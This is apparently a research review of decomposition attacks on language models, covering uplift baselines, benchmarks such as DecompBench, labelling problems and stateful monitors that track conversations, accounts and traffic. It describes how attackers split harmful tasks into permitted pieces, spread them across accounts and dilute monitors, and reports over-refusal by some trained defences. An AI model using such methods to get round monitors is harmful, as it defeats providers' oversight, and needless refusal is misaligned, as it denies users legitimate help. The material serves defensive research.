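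The baselines also leave out search engines. Brown and colleagues argue that web searches and unsafe open models are enough for most existing safety tasks, but their baseline is a weak model without a search engine. In the biology experiment by Russinovich and colleagues, the orchestrator working alone also had to rely on its own knowledge. A textbook fact supplied by the target model would therefore count as uplift in both experiments. The uplift is probably lower for an attacker who can search and read well. How much lower is unknown, because finding the right fact and recognising that it matters can be most of the work.

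Equal access to information wouldn't always eliminate uplift. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has an exact copy of the provider's model but can run it only a hundredth as fast. The provider's service would let that attacker try many more approaches in the same time. A provider may also connect its model to tools or private data that the attacker lacks.

The baseline also depends on who is making the decision. Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered the same six CyBench tasks with GPT-5.5 as with Opus 4.8. If either OpenAI or Anthropic had withdrawn its model, the attacker could have used the other's to recover the same tasks. Each model therefore added nothing beyond what the other offered, although together they added six tasks. A provider deciding what to block might reasonably include rival models in the baseline, but a regulator setting rules for all providers shouldn't.

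*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a new open model by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the tools people already have. It notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and it suggests lighter measures for models well below the frontier. But a model well below the frontier can still be a good orchestrator. Replacing Gemma-4-12B with Gemma-4-31B raised the number of CyBench tasks recovered with GPT-5.5 from 2 to 8. Testing the new open model alone would miss this gain. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations of models for as long as a model is available, because someone else's release can change what attackers can do with it.

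An attacker can also keep benefiting from a safeguarded model after losing access to it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) studies attackers who train an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers. If that works, the open model gets better at harmful tasks and the attacker no longer needs the safeguarded one. An evaluator who then used the trained model as the baseline would find little uplift, because the baseline would already include the safeguarded model's earlier help.

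### People as the baseline

These experiments use a weak model in place of the attacker. Brown and colleagues suggest that such a model can also be a cheap, imperfect stand-in for a person without expertise. A human uplift trial is more direct. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't.

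*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a design with three groups of non-experts. The first group makes a plan without the model on one day and works with the model the next. The second group works for one day without the model, and the third works for one day with it. Comparing the first-day plans shows how much the model helps people who start from nothing. Comparing the first group's two days estimates how much the model improves an existing plan. This second estimate is less reliable because people often improve a plan when they return to it, and no group works a second day without the model.

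A trial of decomposition could use the same first-day comparison but allow the group with the model to ask only permitted questions. It would measure how much the answers help a person, which a small model's performance can only suggest. Such trials are slower and more expensive than running a model overnight, and people's results vary widely, so researchers will probably use both methods.

### What system cards measure

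When developers release a model, they publish a system card that describes its abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with human experts on biology tests. On one set of virology questions, the model scored 55.78%, above the 31% that OpenAI uses as an estimate of strong expert performance. Since refusals can hide what a model knows, OpenAI also reports scores that count each refusal as a success. On one test, this raised the score from 63.33% to 90%. For some of the most sensitive abilities, OpenAI tests a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

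These tests estimate what the model could do for someone if its safeguards failed. The card's jailbreak tests measure whether the safeguards trained into the model hold. In the multi-turn version, an attacker model adjusts its approach as it goes. Scoring uses a strict form of attack success rate, in which GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. Neither kind of test measures what a weaker model can complete using answers that GPT-6 Astra is allowed to give.

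The same applies to the headline figure in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. This judgment again concerns the model's full abilities. The card reports that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and performs about as well as that model on them. This limits what an attacker can get from Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 can still provide uplift, since it helped Gemma-4-31B solve seven of nine tasks that Gemma had failed alone.

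Russinovich and colleagues recommend that developers report resistance to this kind of attack separately from resistance to jailbreaks. Developers are better placed than outside researchers to run the test. By running a version of the model that doesn't refuse, they could learn which tasks it can do, including in biology, where Russinovich and colleagues couldn't find out. They could then use the released version as the target, with its real safeguards instead of an added prompt, and run a good open orchestrator on the same tasks with and without access to the target. The orchestrator would have a search engine and the same number of attempts both times.

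## Labelling data when no single item is harmful

Researchers need examples labelled as attacks or ordinary use to train or test a defence. An annotator can label a jailbreak by reading the model's response. In a decomposition attack, an annotator would correctly label every exchange as permitted, so a dataset with one label per exchange would have no examples labelled as attacks.

### One request with two correct labels

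Suppose a forbidden task needs three pieces of help, A, B and C, and the provider's policy permits each one. An attacker wants all three, while an honest user who wants only B asks for it in the same words and gets the same answer. The right label depends on whether it applies to a single exchange or to all of a user's requests together.

| The label attaches to | Honest user asks for B | Attacker asks for A, C and then B in one conversation | Attacker asks for each piece from a different account |
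|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange about B | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The turn about B, given its history | Harmless | Completes the task | Harmless |
| The whole conversation | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| The answers that one party can combine | B | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| The party that receives them | Ordinary user | Attacker | Attacker |

When the attacker uses separate accounts, only the last two rows differ from the honest user's, and the provider may not be able to see either.

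A label on a set of answers also has to specify who holds the set. Three strangers might each ask for one piece on the same day. The provider's logs would then contain A, B and C, although nobody has all three. Liao and colleagues avoid this problem because they combine the answers and have judges compare the finished products.

Sun and colleagues build the ambiguity into their experiments. For each piece of an attack, they assemble many requests for the same help, assign one to the attacker and the rest to ordinary users, and then reassign the roles. Across 64 versions, each request belongs to the attacker about equally often, while its text, order and account stay the same. The same request is therefore part of an attack in some versions and benign in others, and both labels are correct.

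This limits what a classifier can learn from the text. If ten honest users and one attacker ask for B in the same words, the best estimate is that each request has a 1 in 11 chance of being the attacker's. A classifier that reliably does better must be using information other than the text.

### How DecompBench builds its tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents working with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Its criteria are similar to the strict definition of decomposition, but also require the steps to depend on one another and the whole task to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

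The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of dependent steps, and filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 neutral actions. Details can make a neutral action harmful, as when the rows being inserted into a database are false entries in an audit log. GPT-4o therefore split each finished task again, into three to nine subtasks (six on average), so that no instruction showed both the action and the details that made it harmful.

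Seven agents then tried every task in two forms, as a single prompt and as subtasks given one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask, so only changes to the files and databases carried over. A task counted as completed if it passed all its checks, about three quarters of which were automatic rules. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any subtask. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks.

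| Agent | Whole task refused | Whole task completed | Split task refused | Split task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 32.0 |

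Splitting tasks made a large difference for every agent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the logs, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. Refusals also explain part of the gap, since no refused task was completed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 11 percentage points more of the split tasks than GPT-5-mini and completed 20 points fewer, so the extra refusals could account for about half of the difference in completion. Extra refusals could account for about a third of the difference between the two Claude models. Still, at least two thirds of each agent's failures on split tasks came from mistakes in doing the work.

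The benchmark doesn't measure uplift. The researchers tested the weak model only on the whole tasks, not on the easier subtasks, so it's unclear how much an attacker would need one of the stronger agents.

### Not flagged and permitted are different

To check that each subtask was benign, the researchers gave all 1,522 of them to three safety classifiers, known as guard models. The input left out the whole task and the neighbouring subtasks. Llama Guard 4 passed 97.3% of the subtasks, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%.

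One person also labelled 150 randomly chosen subtasks and agreed with these guards on 94.7%, 98.7% and 97.3% of them. Someone who marked every subtask benign would have agreed with each guard about 97% of the time, because the guards passed nearly everything in the sample. The agreement rates are therefore weak evidence about whether the guards miss violating subtasks. A better check would use more borderline cases and at least two annotators.

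The few subtasks that failed also matter because a single violating subtask takes its whole task outside the strict definition of decomposition. Each guard flagged roughly 40 to 55 subtasks. If each flagged subtask came from a different task, up to about a fifth of the benchmark's tasks would fail to meet that definition.

A larger problem is that a guard can pass an instruction that the policy forbids. In some DecompBench subtasks, the harmful content is in a file that the instruction mentions but doesn't describe. The guards judged only the instruction, but the agent opens the file and acts on it. If a reviewer who read the file would forbid the step, the exchange is violating and the guard missed it. Such a case is closer to DrAttack's hidden wording than to a permitted request, and a checker that read the file could stop it.

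Refusal rates don't establish whether the subtasks are benign. Three agents refused about 2 to 6% of split tasks in DecompBench, compared with 7 to 24% in an earlier benchmark, MT-AgentRisk. *Hidden in Plain Sight* suggests that the rates may be lower because DecompBench's subtasks are more benign, but disguising the harm better would also lower them.

Sun and colleagues test their pieces by sending each request once, on its own, to the target model. They keep a task only if every answer passes its tests and the answers work together, which left 262 of 491 tasks. This shows that the pieces are useful and that the model supplies them, but a model can answer requests that its provider forbids. To establish that a piece is allowed, reviewers would have to apply a written policy to the full exchange for that piece, including any files the agent opens, without knowing the rest of the task.

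### Which turn completes the task

If all the pieces are in one conversation, researchers can label the turn at which the user has enough to cause harm. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a dataset with labels of this kind, along with a monitor that tries to stop the conversation at exactly that turn. Their project page, *TurnGate* (2026), defines the closure turn as

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1

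where *g* is the harmful goal and *x*ₜ is the conversation up to turn *t*, including the response that the model is about to deliver. Suff is 1 if this is enough to achieve the goal and 0 if it isn't. A conversation that never provides enough has no closure turn.

The dataset contains 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker explored many branches of each conversation, changing direction when a question failed, and an evaluator marked the closure turns. A monitor gets full credit for stepping in at the closure turn and none for doing so later. If the closure turn is the fourth and the monitor steps in at the second, it gets half credit under the main scoring rule, a quarter under a stricter one and nothing under the strictest.

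This label is useful for deciding when to stop a conversation but does little to identify which request is dangerous. If a task needs pieces A, B and C equally, the label goes to whichever one the attacker requests last. A classifier trained on single turns with these labels might only learn which piece attackers tend to request last.

Another approach gives each earlier turn a share of the credit for the result. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful multi-turn jailbreaks and had the target model answer the final request again. They counted a turn as critical if the new response was no longer harmful without it. By this test, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical and the rest were redundant, which fits the finding of Wei, Lee and Erichson that about half of the requests in such attacks are enough.

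These labels are less reliable than they look. A model's answers vary, so some turns will seem critical only because the second answer happened to be milder. In failed attacks, removing a turn made the attack succeed 5.9% of the time, and chance could explain some of those cases too. Removing one turn at a time can also mislabel turns that supply the same background. Taking out either one changes nothing, so both are labelled redundant, even if removing both would make the attack fail.

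The credit assigned to a request also depends on the target model, not just on the request's wording. He et al. found that attacks on one open model could recover from an early refusal, while attacks on another rarely did. The same opening request might therefore help an attack on the first model but ruin one on the second.

This test gives the wrong result for decomposition attacks. Suppose an attacker needs answers A, B and C, and asks for C last. If researchers delete the exchange about A and ask for C again, the model gives much the same answer, so the test marks A as redundant, even though the attacker can't finish without it. Researchers have to delete A from the combined answers instead, and do the same for B and C. This correctly marks all three as critical, but it doesn't single out any turn for a monitor to block.

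### How much of the label is hindsight

Anyone who knows that a task needs A, B and C can check whether a conversation contains all three by its fourth turn. The closure turn depends on the goal as well as the conversation, so the same conversation may close earlier for a goal that needs only A and B. It also depends on what the user already knows, since an attacker who already has C needs only A and B from the conversation.

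Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, provide some of the best evidence on how stable such labels are. They turned 582 harmful tasks from the DecomposedHarm dataset into simulated conversations with an agent. The dataset marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. In the new conversations, that mark came late about 17% of the time, on a repeat of a damaging action instead of its first occurrence.

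Pramod and colleagues therefore added an earlier label, for the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself. An agent that drafts a harmful message reaches this point only when it decides to send it. They treat any alarm between this message and the completion of the goal as timely. This "harm window" has a median length of ten messages in decomposition attacks.

Claude Opus 5 relabelled 548 conversations without seeing the stated goal or the label from an earlier pass. The new label matched the old one in 212 conversations and differed in 294, where it was typically three messages later. In the other 42, the model found no concretely harmful action. Random variation probably explains little of this, because two blind runs of the same model agreed exactly on 37 of 40 conversations from a harder set. Hiding the goal may have caused the shift, but the two passes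 may also have differed in other ways.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the same message as Claude on only 27 of those 40 conversations. The two disagreed mostly about whether an action was harmful, and less about when it happened. More careful reading won't resolve the first kind of disagreement, because it is about what counts as harmful.

The choice of label can change how well a monitor scores. With false alarms on at most 10% of benign conversations, one monitor flagged 95.6% of the harmful decompositions, but its first alarm fell inside the harm window in only 16.6%. Most of its other alarms came too early, often on the user message just before the window. Counting alarms up to four messages early as correct raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. It's debatable whether an alarm one message before the window should count as a mistake.

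Neither research group has removed hindsight completely, since both use raters with information that a real-time monitor lacks. Shen and colleagues' evaluator knows the harmful goal, although it judges only the conversation so far. Pramod and colleagues' rater isn't given the stated goal but reads the conversation to the end, by which time the goal may be obvious.

The data can also contain hindsight. The model that wrote the agent's side of Pramod and colleagues' conversations knew the goal, and sometimes had the agent act on it before the user asked, so harmful actions came earlier than originally labelled. The leak doesn't seem to have helped one monitor much, since its ability to tell the conversations from benign ones barely changed when the researchers rewrote 50 of them without revealing the goal.

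A fairer label would come from raters who see the conversation only up to a given turn, don't know the attacker's goal, and decide whether to release the next answer. They would see these conversations mixed in with honest ones that have gone the same way so far. In a well-made decomposition attack, careful raters might say yes at every turn. A dataset could then record both that the task was complete at turn six and that nobody had good grounds to refuse before then.

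### Honest requests for the same help

A detector's score also depends on the benign examples. If they are about cooking and travel, a detector can score well just by recognising chemistry. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports that its detector looked better when the benign examples were 183 conversations on everyday subjects written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, an early test set, than when they were real conversations of similar length.

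Shen and colleagues make the test harder by pairing each harmful conversation with a benign one on the same topic that uses similar terms, such as a sociological discussion of drug trafficking that gives no practical help. This tests whether a monitor can distinguish talking about a subject from providing the means to do harm, but not whether it can distinguish an attacker from an honest user who needs the same practical answer.

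That requires a matched control, a benign user's request for the same help. Sun and colleagues had language models rewrite each attack request for innocent settings, varying the language, organisation and tone. A rewrite counted as a control only if a fresh answer to it passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attack request. This produced 11,393 controls for their 91 tasks.

Even these careful controls all began with the same 162 characters, left over from how the researchers had generated them. None of the original attack requests did, so a detector could tell the two groups apart by that text alone. The table shows how well four detectors separated different groups of requests. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a random request from one group above a random request from the other, so 0.5 is chance.

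| Detector | Requests for a needed piece or unrelated requests | Attack requests or matched controls | The same, without the shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier using word and character patterns | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.723 | 0.659 | 0.499 |
| Language model judging requests cumulatively | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.533 |
| TwinGate, which looks up similar earlier requests | 0.782 | 0.496 | 0.496 |

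The simple classifier appeared to detect decomposition attacks almost perfectly when the shared opening was present. Without the opening, it did no better than chance, though it could still identify which requests asked for one of the needed pieces. In addition, some of the language model judges received only the first 400 characters, which left out the actual request in almost all the controls.

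A score near 0.5 is expected when both groups ask for the same thing. It doesn't prove that real attackers and real users write alike, since language models wrote both groups' requests, and Sun and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to natural traffic. Real attackers might leave clues in their wording, but they might also remove them. When the attacker's own model wrote the requests, the detectors scored them as less suspicious than the controls.

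*TwinGate* (2026) uses the same models to split 8,681 malicious goals and 250,625 benign ones into pieces, so a detector can't rely on differences in the models' writing style. All pieces of a goal stay in the same part of the data, so a detector is never trained on some pieces of an attack and tested on others. However, the dataset includes a malicious goal only if the combined answer got the highest rating for being harmful and usable. The pieces of those goals may therefore be more detailed than the benign ones, and a detector could also pick up on that difference.

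### What a dataset should record

For the labels to be checkable, a dataset of decomposition attacks would need to record at least the following:

- the complete request and response, with any files the agent opened
- the policy that reviewers applied to each exchange, and each reviewer's verdict, so that disagreements remain visible
- the pieces the task needs, which of them each answer supplies, and a test of whether the combined answers work
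- the account and conversation each request came from, as the provider would see them
- who receives each answer, stored separately from the text so that researchers can reassign it
- for every turn label, the goal, the standard for "enough", the rater, and whether the rater saw the goal or the later turns
- the person or model that wrote each request, and any template they used

Pramod and colleagues' format already covers part of this. For each harmful conversation, the format separately records the attacker's decisive message, the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. It also records who rated the conversation, the original label and whether anyone later changed it. Sun and colleagues' data include the matched controls and the recipients that can be reassigned.

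Most of these records are easy to keep while building a dataset but hard to reconstruct later. The verdicts on policy take the most work because they need people who know both the policy and the subject. Checking for giveaways takes less work. Before releasing a dataset, its builders can train a simple word-pattern classifier to separate the attack requests from their matched controls. If it scores far above 0.5, they can look for the text that gives the answer away.

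## Monitors that remember conversations, accounts and traffic

If each exchange in an attack is acceptable on its own, a defence has to look at more than one. A stateful monitor is a detector that uses both earlier exchanges and the current one to decide whether to allow a request. Its memory can cover one conversation, one account or all the traffic a provider receives. A wider memory is more likely to contain all the pieces of an attack, but it also contains more innocent requests that resemble those pieces.

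### Stopping a conversation in time

Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, who built the DecomposedHarm dataset, proposed an early monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). A small language model judges each of the user's requests together with all the earlier ones. Liao and colleagues accept that such monitors can work when they have access to the whole history. *TwinGate* reports that a version limited to a fixed window of recent history wrongly flagged more than 10% of benign requests. But that test used an anonymous stream of requests from many users, and the monitor was designed to follow one person's conversation.

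A monitor also needs a way to combine evidence from different turns. Averaging the risk scores of each turn doesn't work well, because each piece of a decomposition attack can score as low as an ordinary question. Ten turns that score 0.1 each have an average of 0.1, whether or not the ten answers fit together into something dangerous. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that such an average is insufficient by construction. It also describes the defence in *THRD* (2026), which combines several signals into one score that gives less weight to older turns. That weighting suits escalation attacks, where the danger grows towards the end, but it is less suited to decomposition attacks, because a piece obtained in the first turn is still just as useful at the end.

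*Cognitive Firewall* proposes four separate checks, three before the model answers and one on the answer, and any of them can block. This avoids the averaging problem, but false blocks can add up. If each check wrongly stopped a different 1% of conversations, together they would wrongly stop 4%.

The monitor can act before the conversation ends. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, suggests updating the risk estimate after each turn and sending the conversation for review once the evidence passes a threshold. That threshold is hard to set because an alarm can come too early or too late. In one example from Pramod and colleagues, an alarm at message 25 or around message 68 of an agent's work deserves credit. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before there was any harm to recognise, and by message 71 the harm is complete.

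TurnGate, the monitor by Shen and colleagues, checks the response the model is about to send as well as the conversation so far. This helps because the same question can get very different answers. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot must not reveal the recipe for its secret sauce, and a customer who knows the other ingredients asks what makes it sharp. The answer "something sour" would reveal little, but the name and amount of the vinegar would complete the recipe. A monitor that reads only the question can't determine which answer the chatbot will give, so it may block a question that would have received a harmless answer or allow one whose answer completes the recipe. Another reason to check responses, given in *THRD*, is that models are better at recognising harmful content when they evaluate a text than when they write one.

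Checking a response before releasing it causes a delay, because the system has to write the response first. *THRD* avoids this by releasing the response first and using the evaluation to raise the risk score at the next turn. That can work in an escalation attack, where a slightly harmful response is a sign of a worse one to come. But in a decomposition attack, the response might be the last missing piece, so the attacker would not need another turn.

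TurnGate depends on turn labels, and the 16,000 conversations behind them are less varied than their number suggests. According to Shen and colleagues' code repository, the conversations are 20 versions each of 400 harmful and 400 benign samples.

Some conversation memory is already in commercial use. Anthropic's exchange classifier can read earlier turns. *Magnet* describes a two-stage system around it, in which a light model checks each new message in the context of the conversation and passes suspicious cases to a heavier classifier. The published tests of that system measured jailbreaks, so they don't show how often it would recognise a set of permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one.

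### Models that decide before they reply

Developers can get the model to consider the whole conversation before it replies, instead of adding a monitor that blocks answers. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small moderator model that reads the dialogue and adds a warning to the user's message. The target model then decides how to respond. The warnings reduced the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks on GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%, but one of the attacks, X-Teaming, still succeeded 90% of the time. GPT-4.1's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, perhaps because of needless warnings. The main results don't include a false-block rate, so it's hard to tell how often the warnings would affect honest users.

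Newer defences train the model itself to decide whether to comply. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, so a model that begins by complying tends to continue. It therefore has the model begin every response with a short assessment of what the user wants and an explicit decision to comply or refuse.

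One version of the training uses a simple rule instead of a judge to assign the reward. The researchers know whether each training conversation came from a harmful or a harmless request, so the rule can check whether the model's last decision was right. The rule also requires an actual reply, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by writing only "refuse". The table shows this version's results as percentages. XSTest and XSB test whether a model refuses harmless requests that may sound dangerous.

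| Model | Safe in multi-turn attacks | Wrongly refused on XSTest | Wrongly refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests, although Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest. Those requests are unusually tricky, so the refusal rate in everyday use should be far lower. Safety was high on average, but the trained Llama model was safe only 58.5% of the time against attacks written by people.

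In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) try harder to avoid needless refusals. Before each reply, their model lists signs of manipulation and makes the best case for both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation. It then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers with caution or declines. The training data included 600 conversations on sensitive but harmless subjects. Seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the undefended model and 31.4% against the best rival defence. The model also complied with 93.3% of the harmless requests in tests of over-refusal.

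These are good results against escalation attacks, but they provide little evidence about decomposition. Ma and colleagues reward only the decision on the final turn, because that is where an escalation attack asks for the forbidden content. A decomposition attack never asks for it, so training a model to refuse the last piece would mean training it to refuse a permitted request that honest users also make. Miah and colleagues include task-splitting among their 11 signs of manipulation, but their training and test attacks come from jailbreak methods designed to get a harmful response.

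### What to keep from an account's history

A conversation monitor has no record of earlier chats when the user opens a new one. In 2025 work on covert misuse, Brown and colleagues tested monitors that could use an account's whole history.

They first measured how well a classifier could recognise individual pieces of an attack. The harmful examples were pieces of their own biology questions, and the benign examples were pieces of WMDP questions. Llama Guard 3 ranked a harmful piece above a benign one 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. For jailbreak prompts the figure was 71%. Training the classifier on a fifth of the examples raised the figures to 76% and 89%.

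The simplest way to add memory is to keep an account's most recent requests. This worked when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but harmless requests could push earlier pieces of an attack out of memory. Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400 and used a language model to judge from them together whether the user was harmful. With Llama 3 70B, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that memory helps most when the model can reason about the requests.

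These scores measure ranking, so they don't give a false-block rate. Brown and colleagues found that mixing in enough harmless requests still raised the false positives of every classifier they tried. The harmful accounts may also have been easier to recognise than many real ones. An attack in their main experiments made at most twelve calls to the target model, so an account with 400 requests, half of them harmful, would contain the pieces of many attacks. Someone who wanted only one forbidden answer would leave much less evidence.

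The buffer can also miss pieces of a decomposition attack, because it keeps the requests that look most suspicious on their own, and a well-made piece doesn't. *Magnet* addresses this by recording what the user has obtained instead of how suspicious each request seemed.

It first measured how much the attacker gains by starting new sessions. Nine models attempted two harmful tasks, phishing and making an incendiary weapon, which an expert had already split into pieces. An attempt succeeded if the combined results earned at least half the points in a marking scheme. The average success rate was 18.7% with all the pieces in one prompt, 26% with the pieces in separate turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with each piece in a new session. Refusals also became less common among the failed attempts. But some of the pieces came with an invented innocent purpose, so a strict reviewer might not have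 permitted all of them.

The Magnet detector relies on experts to list the components of each known attack. Suppose an attack has five components and the provider flags anyone who obtains four. A language model reads the assistant's outputs in each session and records a 1 for each component they contain and a 0 for each one they don't. If one session produces the first two components, the model records 11000. If a later session produces the second and third, it records 01100. A component stays in the account's inventory once any session has produced it, so the inventory is then 11100, one component short of being flagged. The inventory resembles the table kept by the audit expert for databases, which tracked what its earlier answers had revealed.

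*Magnet* compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks a detector catches.

| What the detector uses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet's inventory | about 95.5% | 75.0% |

The paper's text does not include a precision figure for the inventory, but the inventory's recall and combined score of 84.0% imply a precision of about 95.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from looking across sessions, whatever the method. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, the inventory caught only about five more attacks than the list of suspicious messages did.

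*Magnet* argues that the inventory is also harder to overwhelm with repeated messages. When the researchers copied one session's messages 25 times, recall fell from 59% to 43% with the message list and from 73% to 66% with the inventory. But results with fewer copies were erratic. With 15 copies, the message list had the higher recall, at 71% compared with 62% for the inventory, so the inventory's advantage may be less reliable than the result at 25 copies suggests.

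The high precision depends on the test having about as many attacks as benign cases. In an evenly divided test, 95.5% precision and 75% recall mean the detector flags about 3.6% of benign cases. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belonged to attackers, it would correctly flag 75 accounts and wrongly flag about 3,600, so only 2% of the flags would be correct. The rate of wrong flags could be lower for honest users, because the benign half of the test included failed attacks as well as ordinary conversations.

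An inventory that keeps every entry also becomes less fair to an honest user over time. If each session has a 1% chance of adding a particular component, through ordinary work or a mistake by the detector, a user with 200 sessions has an 87% chance of having it on the list. A web developer's inventory could slowly come to include most of the components of a phishing kit. Deleting old entries would reduce the problem but would also help a patient attacker. The detector also can't recognise an attack that nobody has listed, and *Magnet* tested it only on attackers who stayed on one account.

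### Searching all traffic for related requests

In their 2026 paper on online monitoring, Brown and colleagues built an attack that spreads a task across accounts, and then a monitor to catch it. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave narrow tasks to GPT-5.2 agents without stating the overall goal. On a set of difficult CyBench tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved none on its own but 36.7% to 40.0% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time, almost always caught a decomposition attack within a single context, but at a similar false-positive rate it caught the distributed attack only about 20% of the time.

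The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. **Cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which contain related requests from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates.
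4. **Read across accounts.** In rare cases, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in its cluster and decides whether to refuse it.

The last step happens if the new request is suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse, or if enough evidence has built up in the cluster. The system measures this evidence by adding up the highest scores. For example, a provider might require four requests with scores of at least 0.3 and a total of at least 1.5. Four requests from different accounts that scored 0.4 each would then trigger a review, although none would have done so alone.

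Clustering reduces the computation needed for each new request. If a million past requests form 10,000 clusters, the system makes 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. About 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay because it never reaches the model that reads across accounts.

Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among conversations from coding agents and web assistants. The table compares the two monitors at different settings.

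| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor was better in each comparison. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request, even a late one, so these figures don't show how much the attacker had already achieved. Brown and colleagues measured that separately and found that the stateful monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier. Its advantage shrank as benign traffic grew.

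The benign traffic may also have made detection easier. The test policy forbade exploiting security flaws and allowed ordinary software work, and the benign conversations came mainly from ordinary work. They were not matched controls, so some of the monitor's success could come from recognising security work rather than recognising that several requests belonged to one attack.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor attacked it for two months, and Brown and colleagues used the weaknesses this exposed to improve it. The testing showed that the monitor also helped against repeated jailbreaks.

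### Finding requests with the same purpose

Clustering by meaning works less well when the pieces of an attack don't resemble one another. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project that requires separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding model might place these questions far apart.

Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small embedding model to place questions from the same task close together. When a new request arrives, their system finds the most similar past requests and gives the whole set to a guard model. The guard model infers the probable task behind the requests and classifies that task as harmful or harmless.

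With Llama-3.1-8B as the guard, retrieving five past requests instead of one raised recall from 49.5% to 76.5%. Precision with five was 91.2%. The larger Qwen3-14B flagged less readily, with 95.3% precision but only 58.5% recall. Finding the right requests solves only part of the problem, since Llama's recall was still only 77.5% when the researchers gave it five pieces that definitely came from the same task.

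Similar requests from other tasks reduced the trained model's accuracy more than volume alone did. Among 50,000 real user queries, the model's top result came from the same task as the test question 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% after the researchers added five closely related questions from other tasks for every test question. Real traffic is likely to contain many requests similar to an attacker's, since other people study and work in the same fields.

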